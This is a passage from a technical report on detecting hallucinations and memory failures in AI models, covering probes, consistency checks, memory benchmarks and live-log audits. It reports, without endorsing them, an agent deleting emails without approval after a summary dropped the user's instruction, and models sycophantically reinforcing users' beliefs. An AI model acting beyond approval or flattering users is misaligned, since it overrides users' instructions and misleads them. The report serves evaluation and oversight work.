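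One version of the probe leaves the model unchanged. The other also trains LoRA adapters, small additions to the model that can slightly change what it writes. These are the AUROC scores for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

| Test | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Plain probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
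| Short trivia answers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The training data included no medical or mathematics test questions of these kinds, so the probes worked well on unfamiliar subjects. They worked better than the older classifier in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because the newer probes had far more varied training data. Probes trained only on short answers, however many, scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. The mathematics result comes from ordinary chat models and may not carry over to reasoning models, which write thousands of words of working before they answer.

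Errors in the labels limit how much these scores can prove. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them. When the researchers planted errors in text from Wikipedia, the labeling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. A probe trained and tested on such labels may be scored as correct when it reproduces some of the labeler's mistakes.

Even if these results hold, the probes are not accurate enough for an inline check. With a false alarm rate of 10%, the best probes found about 70% of the invented entities in long answers. Because those rates apply to each entity, an answer with 20 correct names and dates would have an 88% chance of at least one false alarm, if false alarms were independent. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model as soon as a probe's score got too high, but when this reduced errors meaningfully, it also lost about half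 of the correct answers. They consider the method not yet reliable enough for production.

The probes also check the wrong unit for some errors, such as a false connection between two genuine names. For example, an assistant might credit Dana's kettle to a real designer who had nothing to do with it.

Like grounding probes, these probes can check answers that another model wrote. In tests across five models, this usually lowered AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04. The errors of larger models were harder to detect, which is a concern for an operator whose assistant runs on a much stronger model than any the operator can probe.

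A model can build on its mistakes within a single long answer as well as over several turns. If it invents a designer for the kettle, it may then give the designer a birthplace and a career with little sign of uncertainty. In tests of four Qwen3 models, Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first in a run. These follow-on claims were almost four times as numerous as the first ones. This suggests that the check works best at the start of a run of errors, though a lower average doesn't show how many follow-on claims a particular threshold would miss.

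The operator can treat the first flag in a long answer as a reason to check everything after it. The operator could also ask about each later claim in a new conversation, without the earlier text. The uncertainty might then return, as long as the question doesn't repeat the original mistake. For example, asking where the invented designer was born would only produce another invention.

### Changing answers from deployed chatbots

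For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading public chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Its staff then examined several chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions and compared them with prepared answers. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. One of the five criteria was consistency, which required a chatbot's answers to be the same in substance, though not necessarily in wording, over time and when it was asked in different ways.

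Full Fact found clear consistency failures in "a handful of cases", including one where a model abandoned a coherent answer. Many answers were accurate and reliable. The count isn't an error rate, and 22 selected questions can't represent everything people ask, but the failures show that a chatbot's correct answer one day doesn't guarantee a correct answer the next.

A change in a chatbot's answer between days is harder to interpret than differences among ten answers generated at once. The company may have updated the model, or the chatbot may have found a new web page. The correct answer may also have changed, in which case a chatbot that kept repeating the old one would be consistent and wrong. In a separate analysis, Full Fact listed chatbot mistakes it had identified before publishing its own articles, when a chatbot with web access could not yet have copied the correction from them.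 To measure the model's uncertainty alone, an operator should generate the repeated answers within a few minutes, using the same model version and the same retrieved pages.

Some of the errors Full Fact found would probably pass a repeated-answer check. Several models described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout the country. If a model makes this mistake every time, its answers will agree with each other.

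Occasional errors are much easier to catch. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often models get easy questions right every time, and *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model scored 92.4%. If a model gets a question wrong once in 100 attempts and Dana receives that wrong answer, there is a 91% chance that nine new answers to the same question would all be right. The operator would then see that her answer differs from the other nine.

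### Uncertainty is not truth

The main objection to all these methods is that they don't measure whether an answer is true. Alansari and Luqman note that uncertainty checks often miss errors a model makes with high confidence, and that consistency checks struggle with subtle factual mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit for semantic entropy. Probes are a partial exception, because they are trained on examples labelled true or false and can detect errors that show no visible uncertainty. But they still have no access to the facts, so a probe can't detect that the shop changed its return charge last month.

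The usual reply is that an uncertainty score only has to help choose which answers get a more resource-intensive check, as in the cascades described earlier, not settle whether each answer is true. If 500 of 10,000 answers are wrong, and a score flags 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones, it would send 1,300 answers to a search-based check, including 350 of the errors. A random selection of 1,300 answers would include about 65 errors.

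This reply is convincing as long as nobody treats a low uncertainty score as approval. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate in medicine, as one of several layers of protection. If clinicians skipped the other layers whenever the model's answers agreed, the gate would let through the mistakes the model makes consistently. For claims that could cause serious harm, such as a drug dose or Dana's American voltage, the operator should check a source whatever the score.

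If a model gives the wrong voltage to every customer who asks, and the question is common, a small random sample of its confident answers has a fair chance of including the error. The operator can then correct it for everyone by adding the right voltage to the assistant's documents. A consistent error on a rare question may go unnoticed until a customer complains.

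## Testing a memory system stage by stage with known answers

Before release, an operator can run the memory system on scripted conversations to look for outdated notes such as Dana's Leeds address, which repeating a question can't expose. The script determines what the system should know at each point, so the operator can check the memory store as well as the final reply.

### Following one fact through four stages

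In HaluMem, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, a user named Barbara tells the assistant she has just become a Senior Researcher. When later asked for her job title, the system answers "Lead Research Scientist". That answer doesn't show what went wrong. Suppose the memory store still held her previous title when she announced the new one.

| Stage | What should happen | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
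| Saving | The system extracts "Senior Researcher" from the conversation | It saves nothing, or a different title |
| Updating | The new title replaces the previous one | Both stay in the store as current |
| Retrieving | The question brings up the new title | The search returns only the previous one |
| Answering | The model repeats the title it received | It has the right note and gives another title |

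*MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) defines a stage as faulty when its input contains the needed fact but its output does not, and assigns the failure to the earliest faulty stage. If the system saved the wrong title, the later stages can all work properly and still deliver it, so rewriting the answering model's instructions would not fix the error.

To find the stage that caused an error, researchers replaced each stage's output with a correct one and checked whether the final answer became correct. Their system, a small model that remembers text and images, gave 467 wrong answers, and they could trace 394 of them to a stage. Of those 394, 34% began in retrieval, 18% in saving and 10% in updating, which leaves 38% for answering. By contrast, *MemTrace* found that failures in Mem0, a widely used memory system, more often began in saving or updating.

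Fixing the first fault may not correct the answer, since a later stage can be faulty too. Answers also change by chance. When Jiang and colleagues planted errors in stored memories, 267 correct answers became wrong, but 55 of these changes happened by chance or also occurred after a harmless reordering of sentences. An operator should run each test several times before attributing a failure to a stage.

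Software is not yet good at finding which operation caused a memory failure. In *MemTrace*'s test on 160 failures, the best methods using GPT-5.4 identified the right type of error in 54% of cases and the exact operation in 46%. Even so, using these diagnoses to choose which of Mem0's prompts to rewrite raised its score on one test from 59% to 67%. Rewriting prompts without a diagnosis cut the score to 45%.

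### HaluMem's scripted users

HaluMem's medium set has 20 invented users, with about 160,000 tokens of conversation each. Every user starts with a profile, and a script then changes their job, health, relationships and tastes over the years. Language models turn these events into conversations. The medium set contains 14,948 reference memories, 3,122 updates and 3,467 questions with known answers. The long set keeps the same memories and questions but adds unrelated exchanges about facts and mathematics, which bring each user's history to about a million tokens.

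The conversations also contain 2,648 distractors, false details that the assistant mentions and the user never confirms. In one example of an error they can cause, the assistant recalls that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive. The user thanks it and refers to "Linda and Joseph", but the system saves Mark, which in a deployed assistant would keep the mistake in memory after the conversation ends.

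The software feeds the conversations to the memory system in order. After each session that has reference memories or questions attached, it immediately lists what the system saved, checks the updates that were due and asks the questions. Testing only at the end couldn't distinguish a fact the system never saved from one it saved and later overwrote. But a question asked right after a session reveals little about whether the system will still have the memory fifty sessions later.

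For saving, the main measures are

memory recall = reference memories saved correctly / all reference memories

memory accuracy = sum of the saved memories' correctness scores / number of saved memories

false memory resistance = distractors not saved / all distractors.

For updating, all three measures have the same denominator:

update accuracy = correct updates / updates due

update error rate = wrong updates / updates due

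update omission rate = missed updates / updates due.

### Results on the medium and long sets

Chen and colleagues tested six memory systems that developers can add to an assistant. Mem0, for example, extracts facts from conversations, merges them with earlier facts and retrieves them later. Mem0-Graph also stores the links between facts. All figures are percentages.

| Medium set | Recall | Accuracy | Resistance | Updates correct | Updates wrong | Updates missed | Questions right |
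|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 25.5 | 0.45 | 74.0 | 53.0 |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3 | 61.9 | 55.7 | 24.5 | 0.26 | 75.2 | 54.7 |
| Memobase | 14.6 | 32.3 | 80.8 | 5.2 | 0.55 | 94.3 | 35.3 |
| MemOS | 74.1 | 59.6 | 44.9 | 62.1 | 0.42 | 37.5 | 67.2 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 | 60.8 | 51.8 | 16.4 | 1.15 | 82.5 | 54.1 |
| Zep | – | – | – | 47.3 | 0.42 | 52.3 | 55.5 |

| Long set | Recall | Accuracy | Resistance | Updates correct | Updates wrong | Updates missed | Questions right |
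|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 3.2 | 46.0 | 87.7 | 1.5 | 0.03 | 98.5 | 28.1 |
| Mem0-Graph | 2.2 | 41.3 | 88.4 | 1.5 | 0.04 | 98.4 | 32.4 |
| Memobase | 6.2 | 25.6 | 85.4 | 4.1 | 0.36 | 95.4 | 33.6 |
| MemOS | 81.9 | 43.8 | 28.9 | 65.3 | 0.29 | 34.5 | 64.4 |
| Supermemory | 53.0 | 29.7 | 36.9 | 17.0 | 0.58 | 82.4 | 53.8 |
| Zep | – | – | – | 37.4 | 0.48 | 62.1 | 50.2 |

A system can have a low update error rate because it attempts few updates. On the medium set, Mem0 made about 796 correct updates and 14 wrong ones, and missed about 2,300. On the long set, its 0.03% error rate reflects one wrong update and about 45 correct ones. Dividing the wrong updates by all the updates a system made gives a fairer comparison. By that measure, Memobase got almost 10% wrong on the medium set and MemOS under 1%, although their published error rates are nearly the same.

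Many updates fail because the system never saved the original fact. But some updates that HaluMem counts as missed may be in the store. HaluMem checks an update by searching for the ten most relevant memories, so it counts a new job title as missed if the search doesn't find it.

Saving more memories raises recall but also lets in more distractors. MemOS saved 71,793 memories on the medium set and Mem0 saved 16,291, which helps explain why MemOS had higher recall and lower resistance to distractors. A system that saved nothing would have perfect resistance, and Mem0's resistance rose from 57% to 88% on the long set only because it had almost stopped saving. Memory accuracy doesn't reflect the number of memories saved either. Both systems scored about 60% on the medium set, which implies the equivalent of about 29,000 faulty memories for MemOS and 6,400 for Mem0.

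The cause of Mem0's collapse isn't clear. Mem0 took 692 minutes to process the long conversations and 2,768 to process the medium ones, although the long set has about six times as much text. Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter time to the smaller number of memories. But part of the input may also not have been processed properly, so I would be cautious about treating 3.2% as the normal result for a long history.

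Every system answered fewer than 70% of the questions correctly. The scores may overstate how well the weakest systems remember, because 828 of the 3,467 questions ask about something the user never mentioned. An assistant with no memory could score 24% by answering "I don't know" every time. This may be how Mem0 reached 28% after saving almost nothing.

### How far to trust these figures

HaluMem's synthetic users reveal far more than a customer like Dana would tell a kettle shop. The average session in the medium set contains nearly 11 reference memories. Human reviewers checked the memories and questions in about half of that set's sessions and rated 95.7% of them correct.

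That review covered the test material but not the verdicts of GPT-4o, which graded every result. Evidence from other graders is mixed. In *A-TMA* (2026), an LLM grader and a person agreed on 93% of 100 memory answers when choosing between acceptable and incorrect. Agreement fell to 80% when "partially correct" was a separate grade, and HaluMem also uses partial credit. *LazyMem* (2026) took the sensible precaution of having three people audit every grader label before it assigned failures to stages. Its graders' mistakes included ignoring correct answers that came with a cautious remark.

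HaluMem also has a conflict of interest, because seven of its nine authors co-wrote the paper that introduced MemOS, the best-scoring system. They have published the data and code, and they report that MemOS resists distractors poorly. Even so, developers who know one system well can configure it better than its rivals. The other vendors' systems have also changed since late 2025.

HaluMem doesn't score retrieval as a separate stage, but retrieval can fail even when the right memories are stored. *SAGE* (2026) audited 763 questions from HaluMem's medium set using its own memory system. The store contained every memory needed, but the top ten results included at least one of them for only 22% of the questions. An operator who checked only what this system had saved would have missed the problem.

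### What newer systems show

Question-answering accuracy has since passed 70%. *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) reports 73.1% on the medium set and 70.8% on the long set for a system called MOSAIC. On the medium set, MOSAIC had higher recall than MemOS (83.9%) and higher resistance than Mem0 (69.7%), so better selection can ease the trade-off between recall and resistance.

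The long-set result is less convincing. It combines figures from two runs. Only 4,163 of the saved memories matched the reference set, which seems too few for the reported recall of 90.7% unless many of them hold several facts. MOSAIC also used a newer language model, and the paper copied the other systems' scores from HaluMem instead of rerunning those systems.

*MemReader* (2026) took its comparison figures from HaluMem too. Its best extraction model reached 96.6% recall and missed only 5.1% of updates on the medium set, but it answered 57.0% of questions correctly, ten points below MemOS, possibly because it resisted only 19.2% of distractors. The answering model was also different (GPT-4.1-mini instead of GPT-4o), which may explain part of the gap. The paper's results table marks lower resistance as better, the reverse of HaluMem's definition, so readers could mistake this weakness for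 a strength.

Testers can also separate memory failures from answering failures by giving a model the correct memories. *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) did this with 20 models and 61,210 questions. Given the correct memories, the models answered between 79% and 96% of questions correctly. When they had to build and search their own memory, open models averaged 48% and proprietary models 57%. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 96% to 70%. Current models can evidently use good memories when they have them, and most of the loss occurs in creating and finding those memories.

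Tao and colleagues also tested saving, updating and retrieval separately, giving each stage correct input so that earlier mistakes couldn't affect it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at saving, although it captured only 24% of the reference memories. In the full test it answered only 42% of questions correctly, partly because it declined to answer another 42%, so the saving score alone would have been a poor basis for choosing a model.

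### What end-to-end tests add

An end-to-end test scores only the final answer, so it works on products whose memory store outsiders can't inspect. HaluMem has no scores for how well Zep saves memories because Zep offered no way to list the memories from one session.

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this kind. Its 500 questions test whether a system can recall details, combine information from several conversations, track changes, reason about dates, and recognize when the user never mentioned something. People edited the conversations so that facts come up in passing, such as when a user asking for help with car insurance reveals that they have a new car. Some questions are about what the assistant said earlier. A system that ignored all the assistant's statements would do badly on these questions, even though it would do well on HaluMem's distractors.

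In August 2024, Wu and colleagues had people type short histories into two commercial assistants, ChatGPT and Coze, and then ask 97 questions about them. GPT-4o answered 92% correctly when it could read the whole history, but 58% through ChatGPT's memory and 33% through Coze's. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important facts, while Coze often failed to record facts mentioned indirectly. Both products have changed since, but comparing a model's accuracy with the full history to its accuracy through memory is still a good way to measure how much a memory feature loses.

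LongMemEval can also isolate some stages. It marks where the evidence is, so testers can score retrieval separately if a system exposes its search results. GPT-4o scored 87% when given only the conversations containing the evidence and 61% when given the full history of about 115,000 tokens, so much of the difficulty came from finding the facts in a long text. The benchmark's grader agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time.

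But many current models can read 115,000 tokens at once, so the shorter version of the test no longer requires a separate memory. A longer version has about 1.5 million tokens. Newer benchmarks test other skills. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) requires the agent to act on the latest information, just as the shop's assistant should book the courier for Bristol and not only recite the address. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents remember how particular websites work.

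### Disputed scores

Vendors often advertise results on LoCoMo, an older end-to-end test. *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) found wrong answers in the key for 99 of the test's 1,540 questions, so a system that always gave the true answer would score about 93.6%. The audit also gave the grader deliberately wrong answers on the right topic, and the grader accepted 63% of them. It caught most wrong names and dates but passed many vague replies, which are what a system produces when it finds the right conversation but misses the detail.

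Published scores for Zep on LoCoMo range from 58% to 94.7%, which shows how little such scores can establish. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, compared their own system with rivals and gave Zep 66%. Zep's *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* says they configured its software wrongly and gives 75%, after correcting an error in its own first calculation. Hebb Mind's *LoCoMo*, a page from another vendor, gives that first figure as 84% and says an audit reduced it to 58%. A later score table from Mem0 (2026) lists a claim by Zep of 94.7%, which is higher than even a perfect system could score. Zep also points out that in Mem0's own results, a model that read the whole conversation scored about 73%, while Mem0's best version scored about 68%.

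LongMemEval scores vary as well. Mem0 claims 93.4% for its system, while *MemReader* lists it at 66.4%. supermemory reports 97% for its own with GPT-4o writing the answers, but about 85% with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. Different software versions may explain some of these gaps. MemPalace, a system examined in *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026), is advertised at 96.6%, but that is a retrieval score, not the share of questions answered correctly.

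Even HaluMem's measures can change meaning when other papers reuse them. *NLPG* (2026) lists Mem0's "memory accuracy" as 86.3%, but HaluMem reports 60.9%. The higher figure covers only saved memories that correspond to a reference memory, so it leaves out many of the memories Mem0 invented.

### Writing a test for one's own assistant

Given these disputes, a small test on an operator's own system is probably more useful than a published ranking. The shop could script a customer who gives a Leeds address, later mentions in passing a new flat in Bristol, and says nothing when the assistant refers to a cat she doesn't have. After each conversation, the software would compare the stored memories with the script, check what a search for her address returns, and ask the assistant where the courier should collect.

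*Ground Truth First* (2026) describes three useful controls. First, a model with the complete record has to answer every question, which exposes faulty questions. Second, a run without any memory shows how many questions an assistant can get right by guessing or declining. Third, the researchers repeated every run three times, because whole classes of defects had gone unnoticed in single runs. The shop could add a run with the correct notes supplied, as Tao and colleagues did. If the assistant is given only the Bristol address and still sends the courier to Leeds, the fault is in how it answers.

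## Finding memory failures in live conversations

The operator of a scripted test knows the right answer in advance, for example that the customer has moved to Bristol, but nobody has written it down for live conversations. A check therefore has to use the user's earlier messages and the logged changes to the memory store to infer what the assistant should have known. The checks follow a fact from when the system saves it to the answer that uses it.

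| Stage | Inputs | Comparison | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving | The new memory, and the user's messages and files up to then | Do the user's own words support the memory? | The support was in a file the grader never received |
| Store | All of the user's memories, with dates | Do any conflict, repeat each other or describe something that is over? | Two preferences that apply in different situations |
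| Retrieval | The request, the memories loaded, and the whole store at that time | Should a memory that wasn't loaded have changed the answer? | A memory on the same subject that makes no difference |
| Answer | The answer, the loaded memories and the user's messages | Does the answer contradict or invent something about the user? | A fact the user has just corrected, before the store has caught up |

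### At saving

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, checked 2,050 memories from the ChatGPT accounts of volunteers who donated their data. ChatGPT had saved 96% of them without a detectable request. GPT-4o compared each memory with the user's history and rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported.

Some of the low ratings were false alarms. One user uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter, and ChatGPT saved the user's name. The grader hadn't received the file, so it rated the name as unsupported. The grader also needs earlier messages. When it received only the message that triggered the save, the average rating fell from 4.25 to 3.4 out of 5.

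The fullest history given to the grader also included earlier memories. This would be risky in a live check, because one invented memory could then count as evidence for the next. Accepting only the user's messages and files as evidence is safer. The grader can still read the assistant's messages to understand user replies such as "yes, the second one".

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 84%, for memories directly grounded in what users wrote, but this appears to be the average overlap in wording. Overlap is a poor test of grounding because both words of the memory "eats fish" also appear in the message "nobody here eats fish", which means the opposite.

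A memory can match the user's words and still be unsafe to keep. In Conffab's *Your Agents Pass Every Benchmark*, a talk that offers design advice but no measurements, Ananya Roy of the software company Databricks describes a user who tells an assistant to remember that they are a VIP with unlimited credit. The system should check such a claim against the operator's records before saving it. Roy also proposes rejecting new memories that conflict with stored ones, since missing a fact is better than saving a wrong one. In Dana's case, that rule would reject Bristol and keep Leeds. When memories conflict, the system should instead find out which one is current.

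To find facts that the system failed to save, a grader has to list the lasting facts in the user's messages and look for each one in the store. This will flag some facts that the system left out on purpose. According to Dash and colleagues, OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT shouldn't save trivial or short-lived details, and should save sensitive ones, such as health information, only if the user asks.

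### In the store

Checking every pair of stored memories for conflicts produces too many false alarms. If an assistant has stored 200 memories about a customer, there are 19,900 pairs, and a grader that wrongly reports a conflict in 1% of them would raise 199 false alarms. If software first sorts the memories into 20 subjects of ten each and the grader compares only memories on the same subject, there are 900 pairs and about nine false alarms.

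Dating memories resolves many apparent conflicts between them. *Why Your Agent Forgets* (Szarzynski, 2026), a guide from the memory vendor Hyperspell, recommends recording both when a fact was true and when the system learned it. The system can then keep both "lived in Leeds until April" and "has lived in Bristol since April". The guide also recommends comparing a memory's last update with that of its source, which would reveal a copied record that has stopped updating. A memory about a trip in July can have an expiry date, but addresses and diets have no natural end, so the system could occasionally ask the user to confirm them.

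Duplicates are usually harmless until software merges them, which can lose a detail such as the severity of an allergy.

### At retrieval

If a user has only a few hundred short notes, a grader can read them all after the conversation and pick out those that should have affected the answer. Software then compares this list with the notes the assistant loaded.

Szarzynski suggests repeating the search with no minimum similarity score when a needed memory wasn't loaded. If the memory appears among the top 50 results, the system had ranked it too low or filtered it out. If it doesn't, the search probably failed to match the wording of the request to that of the memory. The system may also have correctly withheld the memory because the user had no permission to see it.

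### In the answer

The last check extracts the answer's claims about the user, such as "since you live in Leeds", and compares each one with the loaded memories and the user's messages. If a claim agrees with a memory but contradicts a later message, the memory is probably outdated. If neither the memories nor the messages support a claim, the model may have invented it.

An answer can also conflict with a memory without making a claim about the user, for example by suggesting salmon to a vegan. Szarzynski recommends searching the answer for names, numbers or quotes from the memory, and concluding that the model didn't use the memory if there are none. That would flag many good answers, because a vegan recipe doesn't have to contain the word "vegan". It would be better to ask a grader whether the answer is compatible with each loaded memory.

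### Details lost in summaries

A fact that never reached the store can also disappear when software summarizes a long conversation. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told to. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, a model summarized it, and the user sent a short message such as "continue".

In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted emails without approval before the summary, but it did in 30 of them afterwards. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with unapproved deletions. When the user's next message repeated the instruction, only 13 sessions had unapproved deletions.

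In a broader test, Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into long conversations and found that only 17% on average remained after the conversations were shortened. This average appears to include two simple shortening methods that kept almost none. Results for GPT-5.4-mini ranged from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the kind of conversation and the summarizing prompt. No method kept more than 28.6% of a set of 126 instructions that people had written in real software projects.

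To check a summary, a grader lists the facts and standing instructions in the original messages and looks for each one in the summary. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) measures the share of the original facts a model can still answer questions about from the summary alone. The grader will raise false alarms when the summary omits instructions the user has withdrawn or details that no longer matter.

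To fix this, Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, keep a separate list of instructions and add it to each summary. The list contained over 90% of the instructions in all three kinds of conversation. In a two-option test, a model that received the list chose the permitted action 93% to 96% of the time. This method seems worth adopting even without a check, since the small model took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens.

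### Why forgetting is harder to detect than invention

A forgotten fact is missing from the answer, which may look normal, so a check has nothing to look up as it would with an invented fact. In Wang and colleagues' email test, there were 47 sessions in which the agent lost the instruction but deleted nothing, and a check of its actions would have passed all of them.

An automated check can't tell what a summary left out by reading only the summary. *KVMem* (2026) points out that two different histories can produce the same summary. "Dana is planning dinner for six" could summarize a conversation that mentioned a guest's nut allergy or one that didn't, so the check needs the original messages.

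A model's own uncertainty doesn't seem to help detect memory failures. *Cooperative Memory Paging with Keyword Bookmarks for Long-Horizon LLM Conversations* (2026) tested whether a model becomes less sure of its words after a summary has dropped an allergy, a budget or a scheduling conflict. It concludes that this check doesn't detect the loss, although it used only five conversations. A model can presumably write a walnut cake recipe with full confidence if nothing in its context mentions a nut allergy. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) adds that an agent that doesn't know what was removed has little reason to look for it. The agent software Pi starts each shortened context with a note that a summary has replaced the earlier conversation.

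A user who repeats an instruction may be correcting an assistant that forgot it, or may only be emphasizing it. Users have good reason to emphasize instructions, since in one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, calling an instruction important raised its survival rate from 9% to 22%, and repeating instructions also helped. A check should therefore look at what happened between the two statements. If Dana writes "no nuts" twice, she is probably correcting the assistant if it suggested walnut cake in between, and probably just making sure if it suggested nothing with nuts.

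### Information crossing between users or projects

If a reply to one customer contains another customer's address, a check against the first customer's records will probably flag the address as a hallucination. The log can reveal the leak if it records who owns each memory, because ordinary code can then compare the owner with the account in use. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites research that traced leaks between users to a shared search that returned another user's entries. This comparison should catch such leaks.

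Members of a household or team may share memories on purpose, so to avoid false alarms the log should also list who is allowed to read each memory. Detecting leaks between one user's projects also requires a project label, because the projects have the same owner.

Access rules also need testing, because the software may not enforce them. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a memory service in which an agent could fetch another group's memory if it had the memory's identifier. The service checked the agent's organization but not its group. After the developers fixed this on May 31, 2026, all 36 repeat attempts failed.

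Private information can also leak while an agent is working. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) plants invented private facts in test users' files, such as a half-completed loan application in a file named "form.txt". It then separately measures how often the agent opens the file and how often the facts reach the memory-writing step, the user's own memory store, and another user's store. An operator can use these measurements to find where to block a leak.

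### Replaying a conversation with different memories

When an answer looks wrong, the operator can rerun the request with the original memories, with none, and with the suspect memory corrected. Everything else should stay the same, including the model version and the logged tool results.

| Original memories | No memories | Corrected memory | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Acceptable | Right | The memory caused the error |
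| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The assistant needed a fact that it didn't have |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The model ignores the memory, or the fault is elsewhere |
| Mostly right | Any result | Right | The original error was occasional |

As in scripted tests, each version needs several runs. If nine of ten answers are wrong with the original memory and none are wrong with the corrected one, the original memory almost certainly caused the errors.

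Rerunning one reply takes little compute, but rerunning everything since the system saved the memory may take much more. *MemTrace* rejects full replays of long histories because they require too much compute. Its diagnostic method searches the logs instead, but finding where to start the search requires the correct answer. In live conversations, a user's correction can sometimes provide that answer.

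*MemTrace* also tested whether it helps to know which messages contained the relevant facts. When GPT-5.4 received these messages and a description of the memory system, it found the faulty operation in 58% of cases, up from 44%. This is another reason to log the source message of every memory.

### Planting known facts in test accounts

An operator can also create a test customer, mention some harmless invented facts in conversation, and ask about them later. The facts should be too unusual to guess, such as owning a copper jam pan from Tartu. If the assistant mentions the pan to a different test customer, information has leaked between accounts. Real customers' accounts are unsuitable because the test would add false memories to them.

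In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) used this method on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. They invented two people with about 83 personal details each and had them reveal these in ordinary conversations. To test saved memories separately, they deleted the chat history. They then looked for each detail on the memory page that users can see, in answers to a general question about what the assistant remembered, and in answers to a specific question about that detail.

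ChatGPT had kept 81% of the details, while the three other general assistants had kept between 31% and 40%. But ChatGPT gave the right detail in only 35% of its answers to the specific questions, so a single "I don't know" is weak evidence that an assistant has forgotten something. The memory pages also showed about 20% less than the assistants had stored.

Planted facts can also test deletion. Jarin and colleagues deleted all chats and memories, waited 48 hours and asked about the facts again. All five assistants still revealed some of the details. Keeping what a user has deleted is a memory failure, even if every detail is correct.

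These tests used real products but not real users, and published error rates from real use are scarce. Dash and colleagues' 4% figure covers only memories that ChatGPT saved, not facts it missed or memories it misused, and ChatGPT's memory has changed since. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) also examines real users' ChatGPT memories, but it focuses on health privacy and whether users had asked ChatGPT to save those memories. Szarzynski, writing for a vendor, repeats another company's estimate that retrieval causes about 70% of wrong answers. That estimate concerns systems that search documents, so it is weak evidence about user memories.

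### An outdated diet, step by step

Suppose the kitchen shop's assistant also suggests recipes, and Dana has changed what she eats. The log might contain the following entries.

| Date | Log entry | Check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 3 | Dana writes that she eats fish but no meat. The system saves memory 1, "Eats fish, no meat". | Saving | Supported |
| June 12 | Dana writes that she went vegan in May and asks what to use instead of butter. The system saves memory 2, "Wants a substitute for butter". | Saving | Memory 2 is supported, but the new diet is missing |
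| June 13 | The weekly review of the store finds memories 1 and 2. | Store | No conflict, because someone who eats fish may still want to replace butter |
| September 20 | Dana asks what to cook in her new pan. The system loads memory 1. | Retrieval | Nothing more relevant was in the store |
| September 20 | The assistant replies, "Since you eat fish, try salmon with miso." | Answer | Agrees with memory 1 but contradicts the June message |

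The first fault occurred on June 12, when the system didn't save the new diet. Reviewing the store couldn't reveal this fault because the conflicting fact was only in the conversation.

The operator then reruns the September request ten times in each version. With memory 1, the assistant suggests fish in nine replies. Without any memories, it asks what Dana eats in most replies. With "Vegan since May", it suggests animal products in none of the ten. So the outdated memory caused the error, and the model can use the right memory when it is provided.

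To repair the store, the operator marks memory 1 as true only until May and adds memory 3, "Vegan since May", with a link to the June message. The search must then stop loading memory 1 as current. The operator also has to correct any summary or other memory based on memory 1, or the system might save the old diet again.

The log will also show which other answers since June 12 used memory 1, such as a shopping list Dana hasn't used yet. The operator can then change the instructions for saving memories so that the system looks for lasting facts mentioned in passing, and add Dana's June message to the scripted tests. If the same fault affected other customers, correcting only Dana's record would leave their recorded diets out of date.

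### When the assistant remembers too much

A correct, up-to-date memory can still make an answer worse. Suppose an assistant remembers that Dana is vegan. Her diet may be irrelevant if she asks for a recipe for her sister, and if she asks whether a vegan diet is healthier, the assistant shouldn't agree just because she is vegan. Contradiction checks miss both errors because the memory is true.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 test cases, each with a request and 4 to 16 memories about an invented user. In 200 cases, some of the memories are irrelevant to the request. Another 200 test for sycophancy, where the assistant reinforces the user's beliefs when it should give a neutral answer. The last 100 test whether the assistant uses helpful memories.

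An LLM grader scored the answers of 18 models from late 2025 or earlier. For the first two groups, each model answered each case three times and failed it if any answer failed. The single-answer medians below come from the paper's figures for each model.

| Model | Irrelevant use, any of three answers | One answer | Reinforced beliefs, any of three answers | One answer | Didn't fully use helpful memories |
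|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 1.5% | 59% | 36% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 6.5% | 87.5% | 76% | 2% |
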